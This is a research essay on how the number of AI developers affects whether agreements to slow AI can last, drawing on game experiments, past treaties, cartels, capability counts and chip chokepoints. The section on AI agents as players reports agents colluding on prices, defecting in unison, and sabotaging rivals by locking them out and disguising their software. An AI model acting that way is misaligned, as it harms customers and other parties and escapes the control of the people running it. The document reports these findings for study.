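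The largest experiment, reported in *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* (Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues, 2019), compared groups of about 100 and 1,000 people. Once a day for 14 days, volunteers decided how many of 10 points to contribute. Each point contributed produced ten points for the group to share equally, whatever its size. A contributor therefore got back about a tenth of a point for each point given in the group of 100, and only a hundredth in the group of 1,000. Average contributions were still almost identical. They began at nearly half of the 10 points and fell more slowly than in most small groups.

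The experiment compared only one group of 1,000 with one group of 100, and players earned about €10 each, half of it just for finishing. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with Olson's expectation that members of a latent group contribute only under compulsion or for a private reward. People will apparently give up small sums for a large group of strangers, probably in part out of generosity and a sense of fairness. It is much less clear that a company would give up a lead over its rivals for the same reasons, because its directors answer to investors who may share neither.

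In these games, players' information about one another mattered more than whether a group had 100 members or 1,000. In two further groups of about 100, players learned how many people had contributed each amount, but not the average. Many then gave everything, and many gave nothing. In two groups that saw both the average and the full breakdown, contributions clustered around 60 to 80 per cent of the endowment, although these two groups also differed from each other. A body that monitors an AI agreement would likewise have to choose between publishing an industry average and publishing each company's record. The experiment suggests that this choice affects behaviour, but it is too small to show which option would be better.

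### Why more sellers collude less

Experiments with markets suggest the opposite. In *Two are few and four are many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) studied markets with two, three, four or five firms, where each firm decides how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. According to Nosenzo and colleagues, pairs of firms produced less than they would have if each had pursued only its own interest, which is evidence of collusion. Markets with more firms were more competitive, and firms in them tended to produce even more than theory predicts for self-interested firms.

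Other market experiments had similar results. In one, markets with two sellers were more collusive than markets with four, even though standard theory predicted that prices would rise with the number of sellers.

A made-up market shows why adding firms has a different effect from adding contributors. Suppose production is free and the price is 120 minus total output. The firms' combined profit is highest when they produce 60 units in total. Each firm's profit per round is then as follows.

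| Firms | If all collude | If none do | From cheating while the others collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,800 | 1,600 | 2,025 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 900 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 900 | 576 | 1,406 |
| 5 | 720 | 400 | 1,296 |

With two firms, collusion is worth 200 a round to each, and cheating once gains 225, about 1.1 times as much. With five, collusion is worth 320 and cheating gains 576, 1.8 times as much. In a public-goods game with *m* at 0.75, a player always gains 0.25 by holding back a token. Full cooperation is worth 0.5 per token to each member of a pair, so the gain from holding back is half as large. In a group of eight, full cooperation is worth 5 per token, so the gain from holding back is only a twentieth as large.

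Adding a firm therefore increases the temptation to cheat relative to the value of colluding, because the firm brings no new customers and reduces each member's share. Adding a contributor to an undiluted good increases what everyone stands to lose. Games in which each cooperative act produces the same total benefit regardless of group size fall between these two cases. Nosenzo and colleagues cite prisoner's dilemma experiments of this kind, in which larger groups cooperated less, though in some of them the decline quickly tapered off.

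But greater temptation can't be the whole explanation for the market results. If the firms in the example could punish cheating by ending collusion for good, two firms would need to give the next round at least 0.53 times the weight of the current one to sustain collusion, and five would need to give it 0.64. Players patient enough to collude in a pair are often patient enough to collude in a group of five. The rest of the difficulty is probably in identifying and punishing cheaters. If two firms collude without talking and output rises, each knows who did it. With five firms, one that sees total output rise may not know who cheated, and it can only retaliate by raising its own output, which also hurts the firms that didn't cheat.

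A pact to slow AI development is closer to a cartel than to a public-goods game, so the market experiments are more relevant. In those experiments, much of the decline in cooperation comes as the number of firms rises from two to four or five, which is about the range in which frontier developers would have to bargain. But unlike the silent players in a laboratory, real companies can talk to each other, subject to competition law, and can hire auditors to find out who broke an agreement.

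### When everyone faces the same loss

None of these games includes a disaster. Milinski and colleagues (2008) added one in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*. They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the group's payments reached €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. If the payments fell short, the students lost everything they had left with a probability they knew from the start. Ten groups played with a risk of 90 per cent, ten with 50 per cent and ten with 10 per cent.

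A student who pays an equal share of the target keeps €20. If nobody in the group pays, each student keeps an average of €4 at a 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. Only at the highest risk does the group clearly gain by reaching the target. Five of the ten groups at that level succeeded, compared with one at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent. Fear of a common loss therefore helped a great deal, as the assurance game predicts, but half the groups still failed when they faced a 90 per cent risk of losing everything they had kept.

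These students knew exactly how much they had to contribute. *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested the effect of uncertainty about that amount. Groups of ten students could propose a target and pledge contributions before they played, but neither was binding. When groups knew they had to contribute 150 units to avert a loss, they nearly always contributed enough or close to it. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed. It did not collapse when the threshold was known and only the size of the loss was uncertain.

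A simpler calculation shows why the location of the threshold matters. Suppose ten parties will each lose 30 unless they contribute a total of 100 units, at a cost of 1 per unit. If each is due to contribute 10, a party that leaves saves 10 but loses 30 because the group misses the threshold, so none gains by leaving.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 150. Within that range, each extra unit contributed reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This saves the party that contributes it only 0.3, so that party does better to stop, even though the group as a whole would save 3. The parties are back in a prisoner's dilemma, although the average threshold and the disaster are the same as before.

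In the example, either of two changes could lead the parties to contribute. If they learned that the threshold was between 90 and 110, another unit would reduce the risk by five percentage points and cut its contributor's expected loss by 1.5. Contributing would then be worthwhile as long as the others did too. Or, if each party stood to lose more than 100 instead of 30, contributing a unit would be worth it despite the wider range. Neither change depends on the number of parties.

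AI risk looks more like the uncertain case. Nobody knows how capable a system has to be before its developers could lose control of it, or how much safety work would prevent that. Governments could agree on a definite limit, for example on the computing power used in training, but a party that slightly exceeds an agreed limit may not expect to cause a disaster. The students in the uncertain groups could also agree on a target, but they still failed to prevent disaster. On the other hand, many people who worry about AI think the loss would be far larger than anything the other party could win, which is the second way out.

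Milinski and colleagues used only groups of six, and Barrett and Dannenberg only groups of ten. Their studies show that shared danger can sustain cooperation among more than two parties, but not whether it would work as well among three or thirty. The players also paid into a fund, whereas a developer that ignores a pause may cause the disaster by itself.

### Role-playing an AI race

Intelligence Rising, the exercise in which teams act as AI companies and governments, has a much more realistic setting. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. International agreements repeatedly emerged, as did doubts about whether they would last. The facilitators concluded that cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. They also saw cybersecurity and unexpected crises change the course of games,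 which they could not have seen in a simple game with tokens.

The 43 role-playing games are weaker evidence than 43 laboratory groups, though, about how the number of actors affects coordination. In the laboratory, two sets of players face the same rules and differ only in group size. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitators help decide which plans succeed, so their beliefs about AI affect how dangerous it is to race. Players' expertise also varies between games. The teams that organisers added in early sessions had less power than the others, so their small effect is weak evidence about the effect of numbers alone.

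A fairer test would run the same scenario many times with three teams and with six, keep the total resources fixed, and have people who did not run the games record which agreements lasted. Even then, someone playing a minister would not face a real election or a real war. Role-play is more useful for suggesting what might go wrong than for estimating how often it would.

### AI agents as the players

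Researchers can run experiments with many more AI agents than human volunteers, and can repeat a game thousands of times. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) uses these advantages to study how group size affects what a group agrees on. Its agents were based on four language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and every agent in a group used the same model.

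In each turn, two randomly picked agents each chose one of two words. If they chose the same word, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters and had no information about the group's size. This is a pure coordination game, in which no agent gains by cheating and all that matters is that the group settles on one word.

Almost all the groups agreed on a word, whatever their size, but size affected which word they chose. Chance had a large influence in small groups, because a word that got ahead early tended to stay ahead, while in large groups the same word won almost every time. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won in 60 per cent of groups of three, 72 per cent of groups of ten, 98 per cent of groups of 100 and practically all groups of 1,000.

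The group size at which chance stopped mattering varied from two agents in one case to about 10,000 in another. The favored word could also change with group size. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A researcher who tested one agent, or a group of five, would have predicted the wrong result for a group of six. Groups generally reached agreement, but large groups of Llama agents failed to settle on one word from "old" and "young" or from "less" and "more".

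Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, where two of the researchers work, reports that group sizes ranged from two agents to a million. The researchers measured how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible set of recent encounters, then simulated groups from those probabilities instead of running a million copies of a model. They checked that the simulations matched the behaviour of actual agents. A more important limitation is that no group mixed different models, and any agent could meet any other. The task also gave agents no reason to defect, so it is better evidence of how a shared standard might emerge than of whether anyone would keep a promise that was against their interest.

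Group size matters more when agents have to work together on something complicated. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based fantasy game. They shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic measured how many proposed changes each group merged into the finished program, and how much the agents worked on the same files.

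Two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, merged a much smaller share of their changes as the groups grew. Groups of 80 proposed 876 and 980 changes and completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Two later models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, merged most of their changes at every group size, but mainly because each agent worked only on its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their work. Telling the agents which teams to form, or putting one of them in charge, made little difference.

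Eighty agents were too many for some models but not for others. This fits the view that who the actors are matters more than how many there are. But the measure is narrow, because a group can coordinate smoothly and still build a bad product. All the games the agents built were poor, including those from groups that merged nearly everything.

Anthropic also had between three and eight agents set prices as competing sellers, each told to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When they could not communicate directly, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Human sellers in laboratory experiments had trouble doing this once there were four or five of them.

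The agents' advantage may come from being alike. Copies of one model tend to reason in the same way, so each can guess what the others will do. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their part of a project the same name. But agents that reason alike can also fail at the same time. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all adopted the same strategy and then defected at once. When agents had to share a computer's limited capacity and could not communicate, they overloaded it, and in one run only 117 of 2.4 million requests got through.

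The results of the formal models depend heavily on whether actors decide independently, and these agents are an extreme case of actors that do not. Companies and states are less alike than these agents, because their leaders have different rivals, debts and memories of betrayal.

In a further experiment, Anthropic kept the number of agents at three and gave them incompatible goals. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Three agents were enough for a destructive conflict. They soon began to sabotage one another, sometimes by locking rivals out or disguising their own software. Whether they settled the conflict depended largely on the model. In 120 runs with each model, Mythos 5 reached a truce 98 per cent of the time, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended.

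An operator can change an agent's instructions or replace it overnight, but nobody can do that with companies or states, and a treaty has to work with the governments that exist. Agents in these experiments also had no investors or voters to satisfy, and they lost nothing they would need later. Their behaviour could matter directly if companies let them set prices or negotiate, because eight competing firms using copies of the same model might then collude as easily as two. That would change how the firms make decisions, but they would still have to choose whether to hand those decisions over.

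## What past treaties and cartels show

Governments have agreed to give up warships, chemicals and weapons programmes, and companies have secretly agreed to give up customers. All of them had more at stake than the players in an experiment. Some small agreements failed and a few very large ones have worked, so the number of parties does not by itself decide the result.

### Four countries and a herd of seals

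In the late nineteenth century, northern fur seals bred on a few North Pacific islands that belonged to the United States, Russia and Japan. The United States leased the hunting on its islands to a company and declared the eastern Bering Sea closed to foreign sealers. According to *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*, a history by the US ocean agency NOAA, this led other countries to hunt the seals in open water. A government naturalist estimated the American herd at about four million in 1872, but only about 200,000 seals were left some forty years later.

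Hunting at sea was also wasteful. On land, hunters could pick out three-year-old males, which had the most valuable skins and which the herd could spare. At sea they killed many females, and killing a female could also kill her nursing pup and the embryo she was carrying. The countries could therefore get more skins in the long run by hunting only on land, but Canada had no breeding islands and would have received none.

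In 1897, the United States, Japan and Russia signed a *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter*. It could take effect only if Britain, which still conducted Canada's foreign relations, also joined. Britain refused, so the agreement among the other three never took effect.

In 1911 the same four governments agreed to the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*, which banned hunting at sea and divided the skins of seals killed on land. The United States and Russia each gave 15 per cent of their harvest to Canada and 15 per cent to Japan, while Japan gave 10 per cent of its harvest to each of the other three. Each island owner kept 70 per cent. The United States also paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each in advance, which it would recover from their later shares. Russia and Japan could have cut the others' shares to nothing by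 ending the hunt on their islands, so the convention normally required them to kill at least 5 per cent of their seals each year for the last ten years of its fifteen-year term.

Any of the four navies could seize a ship that broke the ban, though only the ship's own country could try the crew. The parties also closed their ports to sealing ships and refused to import skins without an official mark. Barrett's *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century* lists deterring new entrants as one of five reasons the treaty succeeded. A fifth country could have sent out sealers, but it could not legally have sold their catch in London, the market whose prices the convention used to value skins.

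The herd grew to about 1.5 million in some forty years, according to NOAA Fisheries' *1961 Alaska Fur Seal Investigations* (1961). The treaty lasted until the Second World War. UK Parliament's *Convention between the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, and Russia* dates Japan's withdrawal to October 1940.

FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* uses the seal treaty as an example of what a few countries can achieve, and argues that cooperation among many countries lasts only when there is little to gain from it. But the 1897 failure involved the same four countries, so having few parties cannot have been enough. Timing also helped, as the National Park Service notes that the American sealing lease had just run out when the delegates met in 1911, which made it a convenient time to change the rules.

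### Five navies

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had only five parties, but warships mattered far more to governments than sealskins did. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to scrap many of their largest ships and, with a few exceptions, to stop building battleships for ten years. They also limited their total battleship tonnage to the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, respectively. Any of the three largest naval powers could have restarted the arms race by itself, so all three were pivotal.

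The treaty had no inspectors. Its members relied on the threat that their rivals would start building again, which was believable because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide. A bigger problem was that the treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies competed in cruisers instead of battleships. In 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well, but France and Italy would not accept the new limits.

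At the end of 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It walked out of another conference in January 1936, after the other powers refused to let it have an equal fleet, and the limits expired that December. Germany had begun to rebuild its navy by then, but the three pivotal naval powers were the same as in 1922. The main change was in what Japan wanted. Officers who considered the ratio humiliating and dangerous had gained influence, and the invasion of Manchuria in 1931 had set Japan against Britain and the United States.

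Under the seal treaty, a ban on hunting at sea increased the supply of skins, so the island owners could compensate the other parties and still gain. The naval powers could not use this solution because naval strength is relative. A ratio that made Japan feel safer would have made the United States feel less safe, and there was no surplus from which to compensate it.

Still, the naval treaties held back battleship building for about fourteen years. An AI agreement that lasted half as long would last through several generations of models, so calling the treaties a failure holds them to a high standard.

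### Every country and the ozone layer

In the 1970s, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Twenty-four governments and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. Countries have since ended nearly all production of the chemicals the protocol first covered. In *Environment and Statecraft*, Barrett counts it among a few environmental treaties that succeed, and says most do not appreciably change states' behaviour.

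The treaty could take effect only after at least eleven countries, together accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Dozens of small countries could not have met that condition without the large users. Production was also concentrated, with one American company, DuPont, making about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and the big chemical firms expected to sell the replacements. The US government estimated that the health benefits of cutting CFCs would far exceed the cost even if no other country acted, which made the group "privileged" in Olson's terms.

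To bring in more countries, the parties to the Montreal Protocol banned trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. Each new member left outsiders with fewer suppliers and customers, which gave them more reason to join. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the richer ones agreed to a fund that would pay for their switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Either could have offset much of the treaty's cut in CFC use by filling its own growing market with refrigerators that used CFCs.

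The growth in membership therefore cost the early members money but protected what they had achieved. It also left more places to monitor for violations. Smugglers sold CFCs during the 1990s, and after 2012 monitoring stations detected an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned gas. Scientists traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. They could do this without entering factories because the gas spreads through the atmosphere, but air sampling cannot detect a secret AI training run.

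The bigger difference from AI is that CFCs had good substitutes, so countries could give them up and still have refrigerators. A developer that agrees to stop at a certain level of capability has no substitute for the more capable model it would have built next.

### Nuclear weapons and their suppliers

In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers and commits its other members not to acquire the weapons. International inspectors check those members' civilian nuclear material. Nearly every country belongs. The other four countries with nuclear weapons are India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

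The gap between the 25 nuclear states Kennedy warned of and today's nine is, by itself, weak evidence of what the treaty achieved. Kennedy was describing what might happen if nobody acted, and forecasters at the time often assumed that any country able to build a bomb probably would. Most members never started a weapons programme and had no enemy that would have justified the expense, so low demand is enough to explain why they have no bomb. A few dozen countries at most took any steps towards one, so far fewer countries needed restraining than signed the treaty.

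Low demand is a less convincing explanation for countries that had both the skill to build nuclear weapons and a reason to worry about their security. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection. South Korea and Taiwan did too, but they began secret weapons work anyway, and the United States pressed them to stop. The effects of protection and pressure are hard to separate, because a country that depends on an ally's army has to take that ally's threats seriously. The Soviet Union also kept its allies from building nuclear weapons. Protection and pressure together probably account for most of the difficult cases. Each superpower wanted few nuclear states and could police its own side, so these cases favour the view that a few dominant actors can restrain many others.

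They had less success where they had less leverage or other priorities. In the 1980s, the United States largely tolerated Pakistan's nuclear programme because it wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

Supplier control is the remaining explanation. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common conditions for nuclear exports. It now has 48 members, because it had to recruit new suppliers as more countries learned to make the equipment. The controls slowed several programmes but did not stop Pakistan. One of its scientists, A. Q. Khan, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

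*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reports that each of the dual-use goods on the group's lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. If controls could delay programmes that relied on goods with so many manufacturers, they might do more where there are at most three, although a trained model, unlike uranium, is easy to copy.

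The order in which countries acquired the bomb also supports the diffusion view. China tested one in 1964, India in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, each partly in response to a rival that already had one. A country that acquires the bomb can therefore lead its rivals to seek one too. But this effect was limited to particular rivalries. China's bomb did not lead all its neighbours to seek their own, and several of them had American protection.

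The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has never made the leading powers stop building nuclear weapons. It obliges the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to negotiate disarmament in good faith, but the United States and the Soviet Union limited their arsenals through separate agreements with each other. The treaty is therefore a better precedent for keeping dangerous AI from new actors than for slowing down the companies and countries already in the lead.

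### A club that wrote rules for everyone

In 1989, the G7 created the Financial Action Task Force to fight money laundering. It began with 16 members and soon issued forty recommendations, including that banks check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments. The task force still has only about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, many of them through similar regional bodies.

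The Financial Action Task Force is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone. Its members review each other's laws and publish the names of places with serious weaknesses. Banks elsewhere then treat business with those places as risky, and may charge more for it or refuse it. In 2000, the task force listed 15 countries and territories as uncooperative. It added others the next year, and by the end of 2006 it had removed all of them from the list after they changed their rules.

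The governments of the main financial centres, above all the United States, mattered most because banks almost everywhere need access to dollars. The arrangement resembles Nordhaus's climate club, but its penalty is easier to maintain than a tariff because banks avoid listed places to protect themselves.

As the standards spread, though, enforcement became less certain. A government can pass every recommended law and then prosecute hardly anyone, and criminals still launder enormous sums. Nobody knows how much more they would launder without the rules. A small club could probably spread an AI testing standard the same way, but it would have to check that the countries adopting it were running the tests.

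### Why some cartels last

A pact among AI companies to slow down would resemble a cartel, so the record of real cartels is especially relevant. Most cartels are illegal today, so their members cannot ask a court to enforce the deal.

In *What Determines Cartel Success*, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed studies of cartels from the nineteenth century onwards. The average cartel lasted between 3.7 and 10 years, depending on the sample, but many collapsed within a year and others survived for decades. The evidence is mixed on whether cartels with more members are more fragile, as theory predicts. In one set of American prosecutions, 52 per cent of the 79 cartels with ten or fewer firms had lasted at least six years, compared with 64 per cent of the 28 larger ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A study of legal American export cartels found that those with more members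 lasted significantly longer. Another found the opposite, but the result was not statistically significant.

Levenstein and Suslow also collected 19 detailed case studies, and a few of them show how loose the connection is.

| Cartel | Participants | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| Railways in the American Midwest | 3–4 | 1.7 years |
| Ocean shipping | 2–8 | 51 years |
| South African cement | 4 | 40 years |
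| Swedish beer | 23–193 | 29 years |
| Tea | 349 | 3.5 years |
| American beer | 550–780 | 9 years |

A cartel can last without achieving much. The American brewers had a price war in every year that researchers studied.

Large cartels seem to need more outside help. Levenstein and Suslow found that in recent international cartels with more than about six firms, a trade association or government always played a key role in running the agreement. In slides by Connor (2011), cartels with third-party support had 15.5 members on average, and those with no known support had 4.7. Olson expected larger groups to be harder to organise. These figures suggest that they are, but also that a third party will often take on the work.

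*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had prosecuted since 1990. The cartels had between 2 and 35 members and a median life of seven years. The number of members had no detectable effect on the risk that a cartel would break up. Levenstein and Suslow write that every comparable study has found the same, but this overstates the case, since their own earlier review includes export cartels that lasted longer when they were larger.

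Other features mattered more. A third of the cartels had agreed in advance how to compensate members that sold less than their share, and those cartels were significantly less likely to collapse. In the vitamin A cartel, for example, a firm that finished the year well over its quota had to buy vitamins from the others. The seal treaty likewise gave the countries that stopped hunting at sea a share of the others' earnings.

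Cartels that carried out punishments were more likely to fall apart. This does not show that punishment is useless, because nearly all the cartels could threaten it, and when a threat works there is no punishment for researchers to count. The cartels that had to punish members were often already quarrelling over the terms. Still, the result suggests that negotiators should not expect retaliation to rescue an agreement when its members want different things, as happened with Japan in the 1930s.

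Cartels were also more likely to break up when a member could not earn enough to cover its interest payments. A firm close to bankruptcy has little reason to wait for profits it may never collect. Agreements among AI companies could have the same weakness, since a heavily indebted developer may need the revenue from its next model regardless of what it has promised.

Most of the cartels exchanged information to monitor one another, and some paid an outsider to handle the exchange. European cartonboard makers sent their production and sales figures to a Swiss firm, which returned only totals. An auditor could do something similar for AI developers.

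The best evidence for the diffusion view comes from firms outside the cartels. In their 2006 review, Levenstein and Suslow name new competitors and bargaining problems as the most frequent causes of failure, ahead of cheating. Three studies in the review found that cartels lasted longer when they controlled more of the market. The members of the vitamin B6 cartel gave up in 1994, after Chinese producers' share of the world market rose from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993. Admitting these producers might have saved the cartel, but only if they had been willing to sell less. Likewise, a capable company that refuses to join an agreement to slow AI development is a greater danger to it than an additional signatory.

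### How far the comparison goes

Researchers can study a cartel only if it formed, and usually only if somebody caught it. Fifty firms that never agreed on a price leave no record. The large cartels in these studies may therefore be the few that had unusually favourable conditions, which would hide any harmful effect of having more members. The number of members could matter a great deal for reaching an agreement but very little for keeping it. Treaties have the same problem. Barrett remarks that most environmental treaties change little, so the famous ones are a poor basis for estimating a success rate.

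The number of actors also rarely changes without other conditions changing too. The Montreal Protocol gained members while substitutes were improving and after the fund began to pay for them. Nuclear technology spread while the superpowers were extending protection to their allies.

The large agreements required little of most of their members, which is the most serious limitation in applying them to AI. Countries without a weapons programme gave up an option they were not using, and those that phased out CFCs had substitutes. In none of these cases did a large group give up something that each member believed would decide its security. The naval treaties came closest, but they had only five members. The record is therefore more encouraging about common tests or a ban on a few dangerous uses than about a general halt. It does not show whether a halt would fail because of the number of actors,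 because any actor would find it hard to accept, or both.

Verification is the next most serious difference, though governments could do something about it. Inspectors could count battleships, and customs officers could look for the mark on a sealskin. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), inspectors could start counting the chips in declared data centres at once if governments let them in. Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. A developer could split one large training run across several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centres as well as large ones. Most of the methods the report describes still needed years of research when it appeared. It recommends keeping AI chips concentrated in fewer countries, so that fewer governments would have to admit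 inspectors.

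## Who can build advanced AI, and who controls what they need

The number of AI actors depends on how capable a system has to be before its maker counts as one. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, published scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, scores 150. The table shows how many developers' best models reach a given score. Other developers may also qualify, so the counts are minimums.

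| Score required | Developers | Added at this level | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 159 | 1 | OpenAI | United States |
| 156 | 3 | Google DeepMind, Anthropic | United States |
| 155 | 4 | Meta | United States |
| 151 | 5 | Moonshot | United States, China |
| 150 | 6 | Alibaba | United States, China |
| 149 | 7 | Z.ai | United States, China |
| 146 | 9 | xAI, DeepSeek | United States, China |

Lowering the required score from 156 to 146 triples the number of qualifying developers and adds a second country. Some of the cutoffs are close to arbitrary. Z.ai falls 0.06 points short of 150, and Epoch AI's margin of error for Moonshot's best model runs from about 148 to 159, which covers most of the table's range.

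At a score of 151, the group that can have a qualifying model grows from four companies to anyone with the hardware to run Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's best model, because Moonshot published its parameters. A count of developers misses this increase, which is the largest. In spring 2026, an agreement about the very best models would have needed three or four companies to sign, all of them American. An agreement covering every model as good as GPT-5 would have come too late to bind everyone who had one.

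### How far the public models trail

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In October 2025, it had estimated the gap at about three months. Epoch AI's collection *Open-weight models* gives larger gaps for particular skills: about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly (published in September 2026) and six to seven months for cyber capabilities (published in October).

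These figures come from different tests, so they do not show that the gap is widening. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the gap in cyber skills was narrowing. It put GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, its American counterpart, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but judged it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Four to seven months is a fair summary of these findings.

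The lag between frontier and open-weight models limits how long a few companies can keep a dangerous capability to themselves. It is less useful for predicting what would happen if those companies stopped advancing. Open-weight developers can improve their models by training them on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. If they rely on it heavily, a halt at the frontier would slow them too, but otherwise they could pass the agreed limit within months.

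### The supply chain

A developer needs a data centre full of AI chips, and each earlier stage of the chip supply chain has fewer suppliers.

| Step | Main suppliers | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
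| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei | United States, China |
| Large data centres | Many operators | Mostly United States and China |

ASML is the only company that sells machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, as IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) notes. Chip manufacturing is nearly as concentrated. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that in 2019 Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic chips, and South Korea had the rest. Taiwan's share is probably lower now that TSMC has a plant in Arizona, but the company still makes most of the leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design.

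Data centres are far more numerous, but most of the capacity is in the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the European Union's at 5 per cent.

The number of AI developers could double without adding a second source for the machines they all ultimately depend on. An input that many actors need but very few supply is called a chokepoint. Chokepoints are the main reason to think that actors might still keep an agreement as their number grows.

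### Seeing and refusing

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how chokepoints give governments power. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because it is more useful to connect where others are already connected. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

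To use a hub on its territory against others, a government needs laws that let it give orders to the hub's owner. It also needs officials who know how to use the information. Each use gives the targets a reason to build a way around the hub.

Controlling the supply of chips gives much more power to deny access than to monitor use. SWIFT handles every payment message, but a chipmaker knows only who bought its chips, not what the buyer is computing or whether the buyer has rented them to someone else.

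Refusal also takes longer to work. A bank that loses SWIFT is in trouble the same day, while a company that cannot buy more chips keeps the ones it has. In a race, this hardly helps the company. If the leaders triple their chips every year, a rival that has as many as they do today but loses its supplier will have a third as many in a year and a ninth in two. But if everyone has agreed to stop at a fixed level of capability, a defector that already has enough chips to pass that level needs no new ones, so cutting off its supply comes too late. Chokepoints are therefore better at keeping a laggard behind than at stopping a leader. Chipmaking machines are a partial exception because they need regular servicing, so ASML could disrupt factories that already own its equipment.

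### Conditional supply

To hold a large agreement together, suppliers would have to sell to those who comply, identify those who don't, and stop selling to them. Haydn Belfield proposes four institutions based on this idea in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

The first proposal is domestic regulation. Companies planning a training run above a certain amount of computing would notify their government, report their large data centres and share the results of safety tests. Governments would stop companies that refused from accumulating enough chips for such a run. The second is an International AI Agency, which would monitor whether countries follow common safeguards and promote research and the sharing of benefits. The third is a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries that don't comply with the agency's safeguards could not import the most advanced chips.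 The fourth is a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training, absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries.

Several of the details are meant to make advanced chips and their use easier to monitor. Each chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and auditors would make random checks to detect smuggling. An auditor could also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to reply in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

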